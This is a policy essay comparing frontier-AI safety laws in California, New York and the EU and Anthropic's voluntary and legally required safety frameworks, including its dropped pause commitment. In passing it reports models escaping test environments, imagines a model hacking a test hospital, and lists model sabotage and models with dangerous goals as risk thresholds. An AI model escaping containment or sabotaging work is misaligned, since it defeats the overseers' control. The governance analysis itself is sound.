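Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, had a "rather negative" first reaction to the change. They think that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have moved governments to act. Publishing a report in which the company called the risk unacceptable but justified the release anyway would not have the same effect.

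They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for rivals had made the promise conditional for some time. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

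They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adding anything in return, and they acknowledge that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding. They note that it is also unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the more modest commitments it still makes regardless of what its rivals do.

Their case for honesty is persuasive, but all three options are for a company acting alone. A law could add a fourth by requiring every developer to stop under the same conditions. Williams and Freund similarly argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

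### The two bans

California's SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required a developer to build in the ability to shut down a model before it began training the model. This "full shutdown" covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to describe when it would use the shutdown. Before release, it would have had to assess the model and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill would have barred it from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and an early version would have barred it from starting to train such a model.

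New York's original RAISE Act similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" to prevent such a risk.

| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
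| Release ban | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on risky internal use | Yes, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance | Yes, with similar exceptions | No |
| Ban on training | No, in the final version | No | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, then 30 percent, for violations that caused or threatened serious harm | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation |

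Neither final text would have required a company to stop training a dangerous model, so both were narrower than Anthropic's 2023 promise. The New York text covered some internal use because it defined "deploy" to include using a model, but it exempted training or developing "the frontier model" and evaluating any frontier model. On a literal reading, a company that used one model to build its successor was still deploying the first model, and could do so only if the risk was reasonable. The evaluation exemption would probably have covered OpenAI's hacking test.

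New York's attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, so a judge could have ordered a company to take a model off the market. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek only money.

Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk", which is a vague standard. Suppose the hospital-test company's filter stopped only half of the attacks on a model that succeeds in six out of ten break-in attempts. The attorney general would have argued that releasing the model was unreasonable because a better filter was affordable. The company would have answered that hospitals can restore their systems quickly and that similar models are already on sale. A court would probably have weighed the likely harm against the cost of preventing it, much as courts do in negligence cases, but it could have done so before anyone was hurt.

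### The governors' reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In his veto message, he also criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The bill applied strict standards to large models whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting, and Newsom warned that it could hold back useful innovation.

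SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on the largest companies, so the objection about size cannot explain why he signed it. The bills differ mainly in what they require of those companies.

Hochul gave a different kind of reason: she said the agreed New York law built on California's framework and set a common benchmark for the leading technology states. The March 2026 amendment accordingly replaced the original text, including the release ban, with provisions close to SB 53's. Her reason explains why she wanted the two laws to match, but not why she thought a release ban would be wrong.

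### Testing the explanations

The best-documented causes are Newsom's veto, which ended California's proposed ban, and Hochul's condition for signing, which ended New York's. Illinois legislators then largely modeled their law on the other two, neither of which contained a ban.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 contained no release ban, so later negotiations could not have removed one. The committee called the draft "narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "light-touch". Wiener probably left the ban out because he expected another veto, but this is an inference, since the committee's analysis does not record his reasons. If a company released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, the draft would have required it only to publish its reasoning. The committee proposed that developers also disclose whether they could shut a model down, and stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement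 only". Neither provision is in the final law.

The preference for evidence is also documented, but it explains less. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, and SB 53's drafters set out to implement its recommendations. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on modeling and simulation as well as empirical research and history, and did not insist on waiting for a disaster. Such evidence could have supported a stop rule too. Legislators also departed from the group's advice when they removed yearly audits, which the committee had added to implement the group's recommendation of outside assessments.

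Events in 2026 give this explanation some support. In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. His office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments. Newsom may have changed his mind because he now had the evidence he had asked for. But he was also about to leave office, and public alarm had made strict rules more popular, so the evidence may not have been his only reason.

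Some legislators now want to go further. SB 27, introduced in California on 7 December, would limit the computing power companies can use to develop self-improving AI and let the Office of Emergency Services restrict the release of frontier models (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that SB 11 would impose "an outright moratorium". This is apparently the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

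Two legislatures passed a ban without agreement on what should trigger a pause, so that disagreement alone does not explain why the state laws contain no duty to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could read the same biology test in three different ways, but the legislatures used a general standard of reasonableness and left courts to apply it, as lawmakers do for many other dangerous activities. The lack of a trigger is better understood as an objection to such a ban, because a company could not be sure in advance whether a release was legal. Newsom's call for empirical analysis comes close to that objection, but it is an inference that the objection decided the matter.

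In the record, the fear of losing ground is mostly concern for the state's industry. When the working group published its report, the Governor of California (2025) pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the 50 top AI companies. A ban might have encouraged some of them to leave, but moving would not have helped them much, since California's law can apply to developers based elsewhere. The ban would also have applied to a company's American competitors, so obeying it would not have put the company behind them, as a voluntary pause might. The fear is more reasonable about foreign developers, because a state would struggle to enforce anything against them.

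Industry opposition is well documented, but its effect on the laws is hard to judge. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill after this lobbying but did not cite it as a reason. In July 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, even though it contained no release ban, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. This opposition to a disclosure law suggests that a release ban would have met more resistance.

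When Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's commitment to pause was still in place, and most of the frameworks that METR compared three months later also had conditions for halting release and development. California's legislature therefore did not leave out a pause duty because companies had given up on pausing. It required most of the frameworks' usual parts, but not the conditions for halting release or development.

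### Measure 4.2 of the EU Code

Of the four mandates, the EU Code comes closest to having a stop rule. Its Measure 4.2 lets signatories proceed with a model only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires it to reduce them first. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as far as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The rule covers development as well as release, so it can require a company to interrupt training, which neither of the American bans did. It has no exception for what rivals do.

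Suppose the hospital-test company has written in its framework that a model in its third risk tier is acceptable only with a filter that stops 95 percent of test attacks. Its new model reaches that tier, but the filter stops only 80 percent. The company has to stop and improve the filter, even if a competitor releases a similar model with no filter in the meantime.

The rule is weak because the company chose the 95 percent itself and can revise it, as with the risk tiers. The company also decides when the risk is acceptable again and can resume without the office's approval. The office may not learn that a company ignored the rule during training, because the full report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market.

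Measure 4.2 binds only providers that have signed the Code, but the Commission can order a model off the market whether or not its provider has signed. That power is a stronger check than the measure, though officials can use it only if they know enough about the model.

### A promise that becomes enforceable

If a company promises in its legal framework to pause, the adherence duty gives that promise a legal force that no such promise had in 2023. The duty also gives the company a reason to leave the promise out.

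Suppose the hospital-test company's framework says, "If a model breaks into our test hospital, we will stop training it until our precautions are in place." A model breaks in. The precautions will take three months, and a manager lets training continue for ten more days. The company has violated SB 53, even if the model never leaves the company. A competitor with an equally dangerous model but no such sentence in its framework can train for the full three months without violating anything.

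The penalty alone would probably not make the company stop. If the model is likely to earn $10 million a day, a 90-day delay costs $900 million in revenue, while a single violation costs at most $1 million. A lawsuit over a broken promise to pause would do more damage, because it would show customers, investors and legislators that the company knew of a danger and continued anyway. A careful lawyer could avoid that risk by deleting the promise.

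The best time for a company to delete its promise to pause is before any model reaches the threshold. If it deleted the promise during a crisis, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days, and the true justification might be that it did not want to stop. Deleting the promise a year earlier would attract less attention.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that Anthropic dropped its commitment because of legal liability. It did so less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the commitment was in its voluntary policy, and the company had already written a separate framework for the law. The adherence duty therefore probably never applied to the commitment. The reasons Anthropic gave concern its competitors, not its legal liability.

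Legislators could reduce the incentive to stay silent by requiring every large developer to state the conditions under which it would stop. SB 1047 would have done something similar by requiring developers to describe when they would use a full shutdown. Each company would still choose its own conditions, and some would choose ones that would almost never be met, such as proof that a model was certain to kill thousands of people. But the adherence duty would then apply to every company's conditions, so a company willing to stop earlier would no longer be the only one at risk of breaking a commitment.

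## What happens to voluntary promises the law does not require?

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the state bills that became law mirrored industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. The law therefore tends not to require a company's most ambitious promises. A company can put such a promise in its legally required framework or in a separate voluntary document, and that choice probably determines whether an attorney general can enforce it.

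### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. It said this policy would reflect what it believes best practices should be, even where they go beyond the law or differ from it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on its central measures against the worst risks and will meet other legal requirements in separate documents.

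The table compares the two. Its middle column is based on Anthropic's summaries of the compliance framework, or on SB 53 itself where the summaries omit a topic.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
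| Thresholds | A system of tiers for each risk | Four thresholds, mostly in words |
| Safeguards | Anthropic's "approach to mitigations" | Current protections against weapons misuse, maintained or improved |
| Weight security | How Anthropic protects model weights | Current controls, plus research into much stronger ones |
| Internal use | SB 53 requires a description of how the company manages the risk | Logs of all critical AI development; Risk Reports that include the riskiest internal models |
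| Outside review | SB 53 requires a description of how the company approaches using third parties | Review of some Risk Reports; a roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its main procedures |
| Amendment | Under SB 53, publication and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Board approval; publication by the day the change takes effect |
| Who can act on a breach | California's attorney general | Anthropic's own staff, executives and board |

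Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic did not explain the removals in the policy. If Anthropic ran the hospital test, its promises about the result would fit more naturally in the compliance framework.

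By July 2026, Anthropic's compliance framework also listed harmful manipulation as a risk. The EU Code always requires signatories to assess that risk, so Anthropic probably now uses the framework to comply with European rules as well.

Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter than SB 53 about amendments. It requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so readers never rely on a promise the company has already dropped. SB 53 allows a gap of up to 30 days. Anthropic could change its own publication rule, but the statute's 30-day limit would still apply.

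Anthropic's summaries list the compliance framework's topics but don't show how firm its promises are. "Our approach to mitigations" could mean a detailed list of required filters or a general description of how staff choose them. Only the list would give an attorney general much to enforce.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated the company's own plans from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, listing the two side by side for each threshold.

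| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace scarce specialists in making new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded teams |
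| Sabotage important work it has access to | Report on the model's abilities, its behavior, monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | Keep and search logs, study models' behavior, improve tests of its filters, and research stronger security | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

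The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends for developers is largest for sabotage. Anthropic promises to report how large the risk is, but recommends that developers show that the sabotage will not happen. It expects to meet that recommendation itself, but does not guarantee that it will. For automated research, the recommended controls would apply even to a company's chief executive.

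Besides its two conditional promises to delay, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match any significantly better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome the promise to match safeguards because it could encourage companies to copy one another's improvements.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. By April 2026, it had met two of them by launching its research projects on stronger security and finishing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed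 goals for them.

A company that sets and grades its own goals can make them easy. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them, and promises to discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund would have liked firmer promises, such as a minimum staff size or budget for the work.

Anthropic also has to explain in its Risk Reports why it decided to go ahead. If it relies on the argument that the AI industry as a whole poses a high risk but its own model adds little, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

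Outside review is required only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

Anthropic has already narrowed one of the internal checks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) let all regular-clearance staff read the unredacted reports. Since July, the company has had to show them to at least 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. SB 53 did not require it to justify the change, because these rules are in the voluntary policy, but Anthropic explained it in the policy's public log.

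### How other developers arrange their documents

TensorFeed, an AI news site, reported after OpenAI's announcement in May that each major lab now has two safety documents, a voluntary policy and a compliance framework. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly do, but the arrangement at the other three companies is less clear. In the table, the versions in force before SB 53 come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

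| Developer | Last version before SB 53 | Latest known version | Separate legal document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | Yes, since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | The same version, with a rewrite under way in September 2026 | Yes, since May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | Unclear |
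| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework 2.1, October 2026 | Unclear |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | An updated framework, by July 2026 | Unclear |

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now has a separate legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and could reply to a similar complaint that only this document is binding under SB 53.

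Google DeepMind changed its framework less than Anthropic did, and its April version kept the basic structure. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety, cites Meta's framework under a new name. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps toward structured frameworks, but found both limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. By July 2026 all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that these had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked truly independent audits or did not make clear who decides.

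A company can also put its legally required and voluntary promises in one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code with practices that neither requires, and marks where each passage comes from. A single document lets readers see all of a company's promises together, but it is riskier for the company because an attorney general could try to enforce any promise in it that concerns catastrophic risk.

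### Does the adherence duty reach the voluntary document?

Suppose the company with the hospital test promises in its legal framework to run the test before every release. In its voluntary policy, it also promises to hire an outside team to repeat the test. It runs the test and releases a model, but never hires the team.

California's attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also a "frontier AI framework", because SB 53 defines the term by content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the policy contains such protocols. On this reading, a company should not be able to escape the definition by calling its policy voluntary. In a case against Anthropic, he could also cite the company's endorsement of SB 53, in which it wrote that the law would make developers accountable for the commitments in their frameworks and gave its Responsible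 Scaling Policy as an example of existing practice.

The company would answer that SB 53 requires "a" framework covering ten topics, and that it has published one. The penalty clause likewise refers to a company's failure to comply with its own framework, not with everything it has written about safety. If every safety policy counted, publishing more than the law requires would increase a company's liability, even though the legislature wanted to encourage companies to exceed best practice.

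The company's reading fits the statute better, especially if the voluntary policy does not cover all ten topics. Anthropic says its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive". The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" for more extreme harms than SB 53 does. Anthropic uses the statutory definition in its compliance framework instead.

Two mistakes could still make the voluntary promise binding. If the company wrote in its legal framework "we choose outside testers as described in our voluntary policy", a court would probably treat that part of the policy as belonging to the framework. The same could happen if the legal framework omitted a required topic and the company cited its voluntary policy as covering that topic. The company would then struggle to argue that the law didn't apply to the policy.

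Stelling and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that it "remains legally unclear" when a company has violated its own framework. No court is known to have decided since then whether the duty covers a separate voluntary policy.

Illinois's audits probably won't cover the outside team either, because the auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. Anthropic's yearly procedural review does cover its voluntary policy, but the company itself commissions that review and could stop.

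### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

The bans on false and misleading statements do not depend on which document a statement appears in. The ban on misleading people about catastrophic risk can therefore apply to a voluntary policy, but the ban on misleading them about compliance with the framework would apply only if the policy counted as part of that framework.

A broken promise is not necessarily a lie. If the hospital-test company meant to hire the outside team and later changed its mind, its promise was probably honest. An attorney general would have a better case if managers had already decided against hiring anyone when they published the promise.

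| What the company does | Does it break the adherence duty? | Does it break a ban on misleading statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outside test in its voluntary policy, then changes its mind | Probably not | Probably not |
| Makes the promise after deciding not to keep it | Probably not | Probably |
| Skips the outside test but writes in a system card that it took place | Probably not | Yes, unless the mistake was honest and reasonable |
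| Changes its mind but leaves the promise on its website for a year | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Skips a test that it promised in its legal framework | Yes | Only if it also misleads people about it |

The fourth row is uncertain because the laws do not specify how to treat old statements that stay online. The attorney general could argue that readers would assume a current policy describes how the company manages risk now. The company could answer that it made only one statement, which was true at the time.

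System cards often refer to both documents. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to its compliance framework and its August 2026 Risk Report. A materially false claim in a system card about a voluntary safeguard could break the law.

A promise's wording also affects how easily it can be enforced. Anthropic writes that it will "strive" to advance its industry recommendations and describes its Roadmap goals as subject to change. If the company fell short, an attorney general could not easily call those statements false. "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is firmer, but if Anthropic missed the deadline, the attorney general would still have to show that the statement was misleading when the company made it.

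### Protecting ambition or avoiding liability?

The separation has two plausible explanations. Companies may keep voluntary documents so that they can set ambitious goals without being penalized for missing them, or to avoid making their most burdensome promises legally binding.

Anthropic's history supports the first explanation. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its own deadline, and said the delay had produced better tests. If the deadline had been in a legal framework under SB 53, missing it could have been a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. That risk gives a company reason to set looser deadlines and admit fewer mistakes. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that current frameworks may be better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it accountable.

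But a company does not need a separate document for its goals, because it can write "we aim to" in its legal framework and miss the goal without breaking a promise. Separation matters most for promises in firm language, such as Anthropic's conditional promises to delay development and its rules on outside review. Keeping those promises could also be a heavy burden for a company, which supports the second explanation.

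Anthropic removed its pause commitment in the February 2026 rewrite, but this is weak evidence for either explanation. The commitment had been in the voluntary policy since 2023, so Anthropic did not move it there to escape SB 53.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. His account fits Anthropic's stated concern about competitors, but it does not explain why the company chose a separate document for SB 53 two months earlier.

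Anthropic has also asked for stricter laws. Its June proposal for federal legislation (Anthropic, 2026) states that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI" and that complying with a federal regime should not give developers immunity under state law. A company that only wanted to avoid liability would be unlikely to propose this. But the proposal commits Anthropic to little unless Congress adopts it, and a federal law would bind its competitors too.

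The documents show which promises a company exposed to enforcement, but not why. The two explanations can both be true, because a lawyer may want to limit liability while a safety team wants room to experiment. Companies' next steps could reveal more. Anthropic says its protections against weapons misuse are already in place and that it will maintain them whatever its rivals do. Making the same promise in its compliance framework, in words precise enough to enforce, would add little burden. If a company refused to do that even for safeguards it already had, the wish to experiment would be a poor explanation.
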